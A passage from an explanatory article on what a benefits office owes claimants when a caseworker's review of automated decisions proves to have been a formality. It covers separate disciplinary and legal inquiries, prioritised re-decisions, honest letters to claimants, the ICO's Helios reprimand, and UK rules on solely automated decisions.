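A manager who forbids overrides, or who tells a regulator that staff review every case while setting a caseload too large for them to do so, deserves an inquiry at least as much as the reviewer does.

The disciplinary inquiry should follow the employer's normal procedure and have a different investigator from the first inquiry. Otherwise, a reviewer's frank account of how the office works may be used as evidence against them.

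A legal inquiry into the organisation can begin before any individual is found at fault. Where the law requires individual review, as Arizona's does for medical denials, an insurer may have broken it even if every doctor followed instructions. As soon as the evidence suggests that the reviews weren't real, the organisation must tell its lawyers and stop routine deletion of the logs.

### What the people in the files are owed

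The claimants in Anna's files need the right decision whether or not she did anything wrong. If the re-review suggests that about 160 of October's approvals were wrong, the office should start finding the claimants affected before it decides who was to blame.

Deciding all 3,996 approvals again at 20 minutes each would take about 1,330 hours. If 600 of them stopped or refused a benefit, those would take 200 hours. The office should do these first, beginning with people who now have no income. It should also sample other months to find out when the problem began. Some of the new decisions will show that the office overpaid people, so it should decide beforehand whether to try to recover money from claimants who had no part in the mistake.

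The office shouldn't wait for complaints. In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border control system that went live in October 2024 without an effective way for staff to report wrong personal information. People were wrongly held for extra checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that none had complained, which the ICO thought might be because nobody had told them the real cause. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* says the department introduced a temporary reporting system a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The case concerned bad data, not rubber-stamping, but a claimant who believes a caseworker read their file has just as little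 reason to suspect a problem.

The organisation can write an honest letter without naming or accusing Anna: "Our check of your case in October may not have been thorough enough. A different member of staff will decide it again. You can send us anything you would like them to consider, and we will keep paying you until they have finished."

In the UK, the legal position may depend on when the decision was made. If nobody meaningfully reviewed a significant decision, it was probably solely automated, and the office is unlikely to have honoured the rights of the person affected. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the current rules apply only from 5 February 2026. Before then, the law generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions. An office that discovers its reviews have been a formality since 2025 may therefore have made some decisions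 that were unlawful from the start, not just missing the safeguards that the current law requires.
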